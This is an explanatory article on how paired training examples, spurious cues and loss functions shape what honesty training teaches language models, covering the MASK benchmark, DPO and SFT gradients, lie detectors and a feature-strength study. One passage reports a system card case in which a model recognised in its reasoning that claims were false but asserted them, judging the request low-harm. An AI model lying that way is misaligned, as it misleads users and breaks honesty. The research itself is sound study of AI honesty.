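# How the choice of paired examples shapes what honesty training teaches a language model

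## Honesty, belief and paired training examples

Honesty training is an attempt to make a language model (a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece) say what it believes. Developers mostly do this by showing the model good and bad answers, often a truthful and an untruthful answer to the same question, and adjusting it so that the good kind becomes more likely. But two such answers rarely differ only in honesty. One may be longer or friendlier, or come from a different author, and the model can learn from any of these differences.

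Honesty is saying what one believes, and accuracy is believing what is true. People often confuse the two. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a paranoid man who sincerely believes in a bribe that never happened. He is honest when he talks about it, but what he says is false. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that a model can also assert something true that it does not believe, which makes it dishonest even though its statement is correct.

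### Asking for the belief first

To catch a model lying, an examiner has to find out what the model believes, which can't be looked up in an encyclopedia. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, addressed this problem with 1,500 test cases, each based on a proposition with a known answer. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the public leaderboard for the test, uses the question of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths.

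The examiners first ask the model the question neutrally, three separate times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions whose answers should agree with the first. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter. In a separate conversation, they use a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, such as a press statement that would read better with the falsehood in it. Another model assigns each reply a definite position on the proposition, and a program compares the positions.

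The model lied if its statement under pressure (S) differs from its belief (B), regardless of the truth (T). It was inaccurate if B differs from T.

A lie is a statement that the model itself represents as false. The practical sign of a lie is that it contradicts the answer the model gives when asked neutrally. Ren and colleagues also require an intent to make the listener believe the statement. They wrote the scenarios so that a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody, rather than checking for intent in each case.

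Across the 27 models tested, those trained with more computing power tended to have higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Those models dated from early 2025 or before, and later results are more mixed. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a one-person project, added seven newer models. Two of them were near the top on accuracy and far more honest than the earlier trend would predict, while most of the others stayed close to the trend or fell below it.

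The honesty score needs careful interpretation because it is one minus the rate of lying, so evasive replies and missing beliefs count in a model's favour. The lowest lying rate in Ren and colleagues' full results, 13.1%, came from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that was accurate only 23% of the time. It was openly honest in 13.9% of cases, and in the remaining 73% it gave evasive replies or had no stable belief. When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases without a belief, the negative link between computing power and honesty weakened but did not disappear.

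Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a clear case of a model lying rather than making a mistake. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's message) steered the model into writing that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, the model recognised that these claims were false. It went along partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

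*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) counts any statement that contradicts a model's "default belief" as a lie, even when the model is playing a part. The default belief is the answer that the model's ordinary assistant persona gives consistently, over five samples, when it has no incentive to lie. This definition makes the labels clear, but one might object that a model playing a part isn't lying.

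A deeper worry is that no test of outward behaviour measures a belief directly. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that several different states of belief can produce the same behaviour. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) ties dishonesty to the model's judgment at the time of reporting, but MASK asks its neutral question in a separate conversation. If the pressure prompt had changed the model's mind, the model could contradict its neutral answer without being dishonest. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that claim new evidence. In about a quarter of the cases, they skipped the neutral question because the prompt itself supplies the facts, and they assumed that the model believes them.

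They also checked the test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. After it had answered under pressure, they removed the pressure and asked whether it had told the truth. Its self-reports agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases and disagreed in about one in six. That is enough agreement to show that the test mostly catches what it is supposed to catch.

### How examples train a model

The basic unit of honesty training is the contrast pair, which is two training examples with the same prompt. The designers mark one as good and the other as bad. They can train a model on the pair in more than one way.

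Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to reproduce example responses. Designers can use only the good half of each pair. In a variant called self-report fine-tuning, they can instead use dialogues in which the assistant answers truly or falsely and then says honestly which it did. Preference training uses both halves, because the model learns from the judgment that one response is better than the other. Some developers first train a separate reward model on many such judgments to score responses, then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

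Someone has to decide which response in a pair is better. Anthropic, for example, engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other jobs. A worker comparing two responses can check whether an answer is true or whether it sounds sincere, but can only guess whether the model believed it, because the text doesn't show that.

A response is on-policy if the model in training would itself produce it, and off-policy if it comes from another source, such as a human writer or a different model. The source matters a good deal because authors leave traces in their text. A feature is any property of a text that a model can detect and base its behaviour on, such as length, hedging, a favourite turn of phrase or falsehood. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the good or bad label in the training data but isn't what the designers meant to teach.

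Honesty training is meant to transfer, meaning that it should change a model's behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data. For example, developers train a model on trivia questions in the hope that it will later admit when the code it wrote fails its tests. A model that has learned a spurious cue can score perfectly on the trivia without becoming any more honest about its code.

Researchers who look inside models face the same problem. Their usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports probes that tell "honest"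 from "dishonest" conditions in five models. Before fine-tuning on wrong answers, the best probes scored between 0.725 and 0.838. After it, the scores were 0.162 to 0.275 higher, which brings some of them close to perfect. But the study cautions that the probes may be picking up traces of the fine-tuning rather than honesty, and the scores alone cannot rule that out.

Contrasting two prompts is no safer than contrasting two answers. Ren and colleagues recorded the activations of two Llama 2 models under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, then trained the models to shift their activations in the direction of the difference. This raised honesty scores by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger, while simply telling the models to be honest raised them by 12.2% and 8.8%. The difference in activations includes everything the two instructions change, and honesty may not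 be the largest part.

### One question, four pairs

Saturn has the most known moons of any planet, but Jupiter held the record for years, and again for a few months in 2023, so Jupiter is still the answer in plenty of older text. Suppose designers want to teach a model to say what it believes, and the model in training answers "Saturn" whenever someone asks it neutrally. The good half of every pair is the plain sentence "Saturn has the most known moons." The designers can fill the bad half in several ways.

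| Bad half | Its wording | What separates it from the good half, besides belief | Unintended lessons that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confident falsehood | "It is Jupiter, without any doubt." | Truth, certainty of tone | Avoid sounding certain |
| A longer, flattering falsehood | "What a sharp question! You clearly know your astronomy, and as you surely suspected, mighty Jupiter wins." | Truth, length, praise, agreement with the user | Be brief; never praise; never agree |
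| A falsehood copied from another model | "Answer: Jupiter. Among the planets of our solar system, it boasts the largest moon count." | Truth, layout, another author's phrasing | Keep to one's own style |
| An honest mistake, by a person with an old textbook | "Jupiter has the most known moons." | Truth | Give the answer in the current reference book |

A model that learned from the confident falsehood to avoid sounding certain would perform perfectly on the training pairs. But under pressure to hide a failed test, it could later write that the tests seem to have passed, which is a lie but is consistent with what it was taught. It might also hedge about things it knows, so that its tone no longer matches its belief.

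If the dishonest example in each pair is a flattering falsehood, training is likely to make the model less warm. Tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, have already had a similar problem. *FIGS* (2026) examines an earlier test called ELEPHANT, which rates a reply as more sycophantic the more it acknowledges the user's feelings, hedges, or accepts the user's framing. Deserved warmth therefore raises the score, just as flattery does. Replies written to score as low as possible passed ELEPHANT, but most of them failed a separate *FIGS* check on whether a reply gives the user a fitting amount of validation. A reward model trained on flattering falsehoods could make the same error and reward coldness. *FIGS* also compares equally warm replies that reach opposite conclusions, so that warmth doesn't affect the comparison.

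Using paired examples does not always go wrong. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used rewritten responses to find features inside a model that are associated with sycophancy, then tested whether those features merely tracked wordiness or a polite tone. In that test, they tracked sycophancy. The test is weaker than it sounds, though, because politeness was one of the seven attributes used to represent sycophancy.

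If the model in training writes the good answers and another model writes the falsehoods, every good answer is on-policy and every bad one is off-policy. Authorship then predicts the label as well as honesty does, even if the falsehoods are short and neutral in tone. A model that learned to keep to its own style would pass every check on data of this kind, but it could still lie in that style.

The honest mistake is the strangest of the four pairs, even though it is the cleanest, with two sentences that differ in only one word. Nobody lied, because the person with the old textbook said what it had led them to believe. The model believes "Saturn" and gets credit for saying so, which fits the intended lesson but fits a lesson about accuracy just as well.

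Suppose instead that the model learned its astronomy from older text and answers "Jupiter" when asked neutrally. The prompt, the two sentences and the labels are the same, so a crowd worker could not notice the difference, but the training now rewards the model for a statement it does not believe and penalises the one it does. The model may just update a fact about moons, which does no harm, or it may learn to say what graders expect to hear, which is close to the opposite of what the designers wanted.

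Mixing all these pairs together helps, because neither length nor tone nor authorship then predicts the label every time. But truth still does, because in every row of the table the good half is true and the bad half is false. The whole set therefore fits "say what is true" as well as "say what you believe". The same overlap occurs in tests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* discards the questions that the model gets wrong, which makes sense for studying knowledge the model demonstrably has, but it means that the honest answers in that test are also the true ones. To separate the two lessons, someone would have to include questions on which the model is mistaken and label its sincere, false answers as honest, which is an uncomfortable thing to do in training data.

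So each pair is consistent with the lesson its designers intended and with at least one other lesson that would lead to different behaviour in other situations. Which lesson does the model learn, and what determines that?

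## What a training loss takes from the difference between two examples

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the examples are meant to teach. At each step, a program calculates how a small change in each weight (the adjustable numbers inside the model) would affect the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it fastest. What a model learns from a contrast pair therefore depends on the loss formula, and for the common formulas one can work out much of what it learns on paper.

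### Matching features cancel

A reward model is the easiest case. Suppose that it scores a response by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Write φ(x, y) for the list of features of response y to prompt x, and w for the list of weights, so that the score is w·φ(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turn scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If Δφ stands for the features of the good response minus those of the bad one, then

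probability of preferring the good response = σ(w·Δφ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

The loss for the pair is −log σ(w·Δφ), which is small when the model confidently prefers the good response. Differentiating it gives the training step, which changes the weights in proportion to

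(1 − σ(w·Δφ)) Δφ

The part in brackets is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, so pairs it already gets right hardly change its weights. Δφ sets the direction of the step. If a feature has the same value in both responses, its difference is zero and its weight doesn't change, however prominent the feature is.

In the pair with the flattering falsehood about Jupiter, the good answer is truer and shorter and has less praise. One training step therefore raises the weight on truth and lowers the weights on length and praise. The weight on naming planets doesn't change, because both answers name a planet. The formula applies the same rule to every feature and doesn't single out truth as the one the designers cared about.

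The size of each difference matters too. If a feature differs twice as much between the two examples, its weight moves twice as far. That weight multiplies a difference that is also doubled, so the feature has four times the influence on the pair's score. A cue that the model represents strongly therefore gains influence faster early in training than a feature it barely represents.

### The same subtraction in DPO

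DPO performs the same subtraction. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the usual goal of preference training: earn high rewards without drifting far from a reference model, which is a frozen copy from before the preference training. The best possible model for that goal has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y, π₀ is the same for the reference model, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly the goal discourages drifting. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(x). Z(x) would be hopeless to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same for both halves of a pair and drops out of the difference, which leaves the DPO loss:

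−log σ( β log [π(good)/π₀(good)] − β log [π(bad)/π₀(bad)] )

The training step is proportional to

β · (1 − σ(…)) · ( ∇log π(good) − ∇log π(bad) )

where σ(…) is the same σ term as in the loss, and ∇log π(good) is the change in the weights that would raise the probability of the good response fastest. Whatever would raise both responses equally cancels. In a log-linear model, whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features plus a constant for each prompt, the last bracket is simply Δφ again. In a real network, it is the difference between two enormous lists of numbers, and none of them comes with a label such as "honesty" or "length".

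The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it stays the same if both become half as likely. Training can therefore lower the loss on an honesty pair by making the lie much less likely and the truthful answer slightly less likely, while some third kind of answer, perhaps an evasive one, becomes more likely.

### Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good answer in each pair minimises −log π(good), so each step follows ∇log π(good) and doesn't involve the bad answer. For a log-linear model, this gradient equals the features of the example minus the average features of the responses the model would currently write to the same prompt. SFT therefore teaches the model whatever features the examples have more of than its own responses.

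The two methods can therefore teach different unintended lessons. Suppose every truthful answer in a dataset is one plain sentence and the model usually writes three paragraphs. SFT will teach the model to write one plain sentence, because all the examples have that form. DPO will teach it nothing about length if the falsehoods are also one plain sentence. If the falsehoods are long and flattering, DPO will push the model away from length and flattery, but SFT will be unaffected because it doesn't train on the falsehoods.

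SFT can still teach a contrast, but only between examples. In self-report fine-tuning, the model can learn when to admit a falsehood from any feature that distinguishes the dialogues with false answers from those with true ones. If most of the false answers were about geography, the rule "admit a falsehood after geography questions" would fit the data quite well.

### Honesty and length in numbers

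A reward model with only two features, honesty and length, shows how much weight a cue like length can gain in training. Suppose the honest answer is the preferred one in every pair, with an honesty difference of 1. Its length difference is +1 in the 90% of pairs where it is the longer answer and −1 in the 10% where it is the shorter one.

The average difference over the dataset is (1, 0.8), where the length component is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Starting from weights of zero, the model gives every pair a probability of 0.5, so the bracket in the training step is 0.5 for every pair. One step of size 1 gives weights of 0.5 on honesty and 0.4 on length. The honest answer then has a score advantage of 0.9 when it is longer, and the model prefers it with probability 0.71, but when it is shorter the advantage is only 0.1 and the probability is 0.52, barely above chance.

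| Pairs in which the honest answer is longer | Average difference (honesty, length) | Weights after one step | Preference for the honest answer when it is longer | Preference for the honest answer when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 90% | (1, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 50% | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.62 | 0.62 |

At 100%, more training never helps, because the pairs contain no information about which of the two features matters. Every step moves both weights by the same amount, so they stay equal, and the model remains at 0.50 whenever the honest answer is shorter.

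When the honest answer is longer in 90% of pairs, more training does help. The model continues to do badly on the 10% of pairs that go against the cue, so they keep producing large updates, while the other 90% soon have little effect. The preference for the honest answer when it is shorter rises to 0.69 after 10 steps, 0.95 after 100 and more than 0.99 after 1,000. In this noiseless case, long training with some counterexamples removes the influence of length wherever the two answers differ in honesty.

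Training doesn't remove the length weight, which levels off near 1.1 while the honesty weight keeps growing. Given two equally honest answers, the model would choose the longer one with a probability of about 0.75, up from 0.60 after the first step. This increase cannot be seen in the training pairs because honesty outweighs length in all of them. One proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses.

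Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same two-feature case for classifiers. In their running example, the cue is the background, because most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. If the cue agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, the first step changes the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is the 0.8 above. The cue's share of the total weight then shrinks only as fast as 1 divided by the logarithm of the training time. Halving that share requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

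They also checked that an imbalance in the data is enough to make real networks rely more on the cue. They built a balanced image dataset in which the cue agreed with the label half the time, then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although the second dataset contained no new images, networks trained on it relied more on the cue than networks trained on the first.

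### Why real pairs are harder

The two-feature example makes assumptions that favor learning honesty. Honesty predicts every label and differs by the same amount in every pair, and training can continue indefinitely.

Real honesty data meets none of these conditions. A model can measure a text's length almost perfectly, but it often cannot tell whether the author was sincere, and neither can the crowd workers who label the text. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that when the intended feature only partly predicts the label, the cue supplies information that the feature lacks, so a model can get more labels right by using the cue.

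Uneven difficulty is a less obvious problem. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate a big, varied dataset than a small one, probably because a bigger dataset contains more hard cases. Using the cue for most examples and the intended features for the few exceptions can then require smaller weights overall than using the intended features for everything. Training that favours small weights will produce this mixture even if the intended features could have classified every example correctly. Lies also vary in difficulty, since some are blatant and others differ from the truth by one careful omission.

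Fine-tuning is also usually short. Developers often go through a preference dataset only once or a few times, so the model ends up closer to the first few rows of steps than to the eventual outcome.

### Two ways for a cue to gain weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out what weight a cue ends up with for preference datasets in general. They assume that the model is log-linear with fixed features, so training can change only the weights. They divide the features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, and assume that changing a spurious feature alone never changes what people prefer. They also assume that the scores stay small enough to approximate the S-shaped σ(z) with the line ½ + z/4, which is off by less than 0.02 for scores up to 1 and by less than 0.12 for scores up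 to 2.

Under these assumptions, training settles at a point that one can calculate directly. With a single intended feature and a single cue, let h be the difference in honesty within a pair and l the difference in length, and take means over all the pairs. The change in the length weight, relative to the reference model, is then proportional to

mean(h²) × mean(l) − mean(h × l) × mean(h)

Moya and colleagues call the part before the minus sign mean spurious bias. It arises when good responses are longer on average, so length directly predicts the winner. They call the part after it correlation leakage. It arises when length rises or falls with the size of the honesty difference, so some of the weight that belongs on honesty goes to length. Their main theorem is that if either effect is present, a cue like length almost always ends up with some weight, except in datasets where the terms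 happen to cancel.

The 90% dataset above is one of those exceptions, because 1 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. (The exact loss still left a length weight of about 1.1, because noiseless pairs push the scores far outside the range where the straight line is accurate.) But the result changes if some lies are more blatant than others. If half of the lies are blatant, with an honesty difference of 1.5, and half are subtle, with a difference of 0.5, the average is still 1. With the honest answer still longer in 90% of each half, the formula now gives 1.25 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, and length gets a little over half as much weight as honesty.

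Leakage can occur even when the lengths are balanced on average. Suppose the blatant and subtle lies stay the same, but the honest answer is longer in every blatant pair and shorter in every subtle one. The mean length difference is now zero, so a designer who compared average lengths would find nothing wrong. The formula gives 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which means the model learns to favor short answers, with half as much weight on brevity as on honesty. This happens because the model soon gets the blatant pairs right, and their training steps shrink. The subtle pairs are harder, and favoring the shorter answer helps the model get them right.

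A cue has to be balanced on average and also unrelated to the size of the honesty difference. The second condition is much harder to check, because nobody has a scale for measuring how dishonest an answer is.

The theorem is narrower than it first appears. Suppose people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using only the intended features, and the model can read those features perfectly. Ordinary statistical theory for this kind of model then implies that the two channels cancel and that, with unlimited data and training, the cue gains no weight. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, which used simulated people of this kind, the weight on the spurious features rose sharply early in training, overshot, and was slowly falling by the end of 15,000 steps. In this ideal case, reliance on a cue seems to result more from stopping training early than from a permanent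 feature of the loss.

Honesty data is far from that ideal. The assumption that cues never sway workers' preferences is especially doubtful, because a worker may well find a longer or warmer answer more sincere. Length would then affect the label, and a model that put weight on length would be learning the workers' preferences correctly.

### Why more of the same data does not help

If a model relies on a cue because of how the pairs were built, collecting more pairs in the same way won't remove that reliance. Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall in new situations into two parts. Estimation error comes from having a limited sample, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Shift error comes from the weights the model would learn even from an unlimited sample, so more data doesn't reduce it.

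The shift error depends on how the cue relates to honesty after training. With weights of 0.5 on honesty and 0.4 on length, the honest answer has an average score advantage of 0.82 in the dataset where it is longer in 90% of pairs. If the honest answer is shorter 90% of the time in the new situation, the advantage drops to 0.18. If the new situation has the same mix as the training data, the advantage stays at 0.82 and nobody will notice the length weight. A test set drawn from the same source as the training pairs therefore provides little information about transfer.

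Moya and colleagues tested this on a small neural network that received a scrambled mixture of intended and spurious features. They measured how often it picked the better option when the spurious features favoured the worse one. According to *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the same work, the network scored about 25% whether it trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. Guessing would have scored 50%. However, the settings made a spurious feature easier to learn, since one had a noise level of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the intended features. That imbalance is a fair approximation of the one between length and honesty, but not every dataset has it.

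Their language-model experiment used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and several other details did not affect quality, but they correlated with it almost perfectly in the training data. Every label was correct. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when that correlation held, 74% when the irrelevant details were uncorrelated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed.

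So correct labels alone do not prevent the problem, at least in a small model with an extremely strong cue. The model did learn something about real quality, since 64% is well above chance. Some of the details listed as irrelevant are also debatable, because many guests would pay for a newer building or a larger lobby, and the model may have favored them before this training.

A larger gap between this theory and honesty training is that a log-linear model can only reweight features it already has. As *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* acknowledges, training could also change a real network's beliefs or how it represents a feature. That matters more for honesty than for hotels, because training on a pair such as "Saturn" and "Jupiter" may change what the model believes without changing its weight on honesty.

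### Comparing the methods on planted cues

DPO subtracts one answer from another and SFT does not, so one of them might resist spurious cues better in general. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, along with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad and so needs no pairs. The researchers planted artificial patterns, at a strength of either 10% or 90%, in training data for mathematical reasoning, instruction-following under constraints, and answering questions about a document.

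They tested two kinds of flaw. In "feature ambiguity", an irrelevant feature, such as length in the example above, predicts the right response alongside the relevant feature. In "distributional narrowness", the training examples cover only a small part of the task.

The stronger pattern often, but not always, made the models worse. No method did best on every task. DPO and KTO held up relatively well in mathematics, while SFT did better on tasks that depended on a lot of context.

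The subtraction may explain the mixed result. It cancels whatever the two responses share and leaves whatever separates them, so whether it helps depends on where the planted pattern appears. If the pattern is in all the good responses and all the bad ones, a model can learn it from SFT but not from DPO. If it appears on only one side, DPO trains the model on it directly. None of the three tasks was about honesty, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer one method for honesty training. It does suggest that switching methods is a poor substitute for checking how the examples differ.

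## Which cue a model learns when several predict the same label

If the honest answer is also the longer one in every pair, the loss doesn't favor either cue. In the two-feature reward model, honesty and length gained equal weight only because the example made both differences the same size. By the time honesty training starts, a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text and represents some features much more strongly than others. An August 2026 study of feature strength measured how much this matters by making pairs of features, including lying, compete for the same label.

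### Making two features compete

The study's running example is a classifier that should tell computer code from prose. In its training data, all the code happens to be in Spanish and all the prose in English.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, label X | Test |
| Prose | Test | Training, label Y |

The rules "X means code" and "X means Spanish" both fit the training data perfectly. They give different labels to the other two kinds of text, which the researchers kept for testing. A model that learned the code rule will label Spanish prose Y, and one that learned the Spanish rule will label it X. The fine-tuned model labeled text by language.

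The researchers repeated this with 37 features, ranging from hedging and formal style to a planted nonsense word. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 made a workable grid. They trained on each grid in both directions (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which gave 1,326 contests. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features.

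To score a contest, they took the log-odds that the classifier gave to the label matching feature A over the label matching feature B, averaged over the two test cells. The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They then looked for a single number s for each feature, its strength, such that

score of A against B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. If language had a strength of 10 and code a strength of 4, the predicted score would be 6 nats, or odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of language.

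A single number for each feature's strength was enough to predict most results. When the researchers left out one pair and calculated the strengths from all the others, they predicted the missing pair's winner correctly in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. In fine-tuning, when feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time. Text length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, so the ranking doesn't seem to be a side effect of some passages being longer.

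### Falsehood is a weak feature

When lying and some obvious property of the text predicted the same label, a classifier usually learned the obvious property. Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest.

One test checked whether the classifier relied on falsehood or emotional tone. It included an emotionally flat passage about the tides in which every sentence was false, starting with the claim that an Emperor Neptune VII had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic. The classifier still sorted the passage by its flat tone, at odds of about 270 to 1.

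In the study, "lying" means making a clearly false factual claim, whatever the writer believed, which is more strictly called falsehood. Honesty is probably harder to learn than factual accuracy, because a text doesn't show what its author believed. A model judging its own statements might do better, since it may have some internal trace of what it believes, but these contests used passages written by another model.

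For probes, simple geometry explains most of the ranking. Let a be the average change in a model's activations when the first feature is present rather than absent, and b the same for the second feature. In training, the two features always appear together, so the averages of the two classes differ by a + b, and a simple probe measures how far a passage lies in that direction. A test passage with only the first feature lies (a − b)/2 away from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

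½(a − b) · (a + b) = ½(|a|² − |b|²)

The mixed terms cancel, and the feature that moves the activations further dominates. If language moves them three times as far as falsehood does, its term is nine times as large because the distances are squared. The same squaring appeared in the reward model.

Fine-tuning follows this rule less closely. Many features were much stronger in fine-tuning than expected from their effect on the average activations, especially marks inserted by a program, such as a fixed opening sentence. The researchers could not establish why, but they suspect that a fine-tuned model learns to attend to such a mark in one place, whereas averaging over the whole passage dilutes it. A stock phrase that opens every honest answer in a dataset could therefore influence the trained model more than one would expect from a probe.

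If falsehood is a weak feature, lie detectors should tend to learn other features instead. Consistent with this, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that detectors fine-tuned on open-source models' own lies barely beat prompted detectors on unfamiliar cases.

### What changed the winner

The easiest intervention was to replace the neutral prompt with one that described the intended feature and told the model to ignore every other property of the text. In fine-tuning, this made the classifier rely more on the named feature in the large majority of conditions, and it usually helped when the classifier had favoured a competing feature. Naming a few of the strongest features made the classifier rely on them less, perhaps because it already relied on them heavily.

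The instruction barely affected the probes, even though it came before the passage. Naming the feature changed the model's answer but had little effect on how it represented the passage. Stating in the prompt that only honesty counts would probably help when fine-tuning a classifier to recognise honesty, but the same instruction is unlikely to help a probe. The researchers did not test whether it would help a chat model in preference training.

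Greater model size helped somewhat. In Qwen3.6-27B, which is about 16 times as large, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features. Harmful advice gained the most and lying gained much less, so lying stayed near the bottom of the ranking. But naming the feature worked well at this size, even for lying. A larger model knows more facts, which must help it recognise false claims, but ignorance can't be the whole explanation when a model doesn't recognise a passage about Emperor Neptune as false.

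Making the weaker feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, shifted fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 nats on average and probes by only 0.22. In fine-tuning, this reversed the preference in 58% of the cases where the two features were nearly tied, but not where one led clearly, by 10 to 30 nats. More blatant lies in the training data would therefore help if falsehood were already nearly as strong as the competing feature, which it seldom is.

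Reversing the correlation between two features can change which one a model learns. When the researchers trained a model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned mood, but when they paired confidence with sadness and hedging with happiness, it learned confidence. Sycophancy and hedging showed the same kind of reversal, so whether the sycophantic replies hedge or sound sure can determine which of the two features a model learns. This happened almost only in fine-tuning, and mostly between features that were already correlated in the model's activations. The researchers found no rule that predicted it. A single strength score per feature can't capture this effect, and honesty data contains many related features like these.

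Counterexamples also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. This is a little surprising, because in the simple theory of the first training step, the effect depends on the share. If the result holds for honesty data, the same number of counterexamples would help about as much in a large dataset as in a small one.

The researchers also tried adding one of the two missing cells in full. In an honesty dataset with long honest answers and short dishonest ones, this would mean adding short honest answers but still no long lies. Across all the pairs, this moved nearly every classifier 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, which was enough to get the cell still missing right in 69% of cases. The addition regularly failed when the original gap was wider than about 12.7 nats, and most of those failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. A model could learn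 from short honest answers that brevity is acceptable and still treat a long lie as good.

In about 40% of fine-tuning runs where two features were nearly equal, the model learned neither and gave almost every passage the same label. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

### From labels to behaviour

Honesty training changes what a model writes, so the researchers also tested whether the ranking held beyond classifiers. They taught models to behave in one of two ways depending on the passage, such as answering truthfully after one kind and lying after the other. In every pair with a clear winner, the feature that had won in the labelling test also controlled the behaviour. The behaviour followed the predicted feature in 90% of cases on average, a score of +0.80 on a scale where +1 means it always does and 0 means no relation.

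The training method made almost no difference, with DPO scoring +0.80 and SFT +0.81. Similarly, in the reward models, when answer quality varied with style, the style features that had won as labels also dominated the reward. Refusing followed the predicted feature about as closely (+0.83), while caution (+0.60) and disclosure (+0.56) followed it more loosely.

This part of the study is the closest to honesty training, but its evidence is relatively limited. It used an earlier set of 21 features, and clear winners are the easiest to predict. In another check, where six features competed at once, the probes and fine-tuning agreed only partly. Honesty training may face the same problem, because two answers to the same question can easily differ in six ways.

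The study has other considerable limits. Its largest models have about 30 billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, and its main contests between cues all use perfect correlations. A human designed the experiments, but AI systems did most of the work of running them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct, but thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong and worried most about the system that generated the passages.

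Some of the results have independent support. In separate reinforcement learning experiments on synthetic and natural-language tasks, features that a model could more easily extract after pre-training were more likely to influence its final behaviour. Lying also ranked low across several kinds of measurement. Only a serious fault in the passages would overturn that result, though such a fault is possible.

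### Weak cues in real preference data

In real preference data, a cue rarely correlates perfectly with the label. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of weaker correlations, testing reward models and chat models acting as judges for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

Comparing ordinary answers would have mixed these features together, so the researchers made pairs by rewriting. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions because any rewrite leaves traces of its own, and comparing an original with a rewrite would have measured those traces too.

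Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each bias and took the majority vote of three people on each pair. For vagueness, the three people were the researchers, because the questions required expert knowledge. The models preferred the version with the added feature in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%, a rate the researchers call miscalibration.

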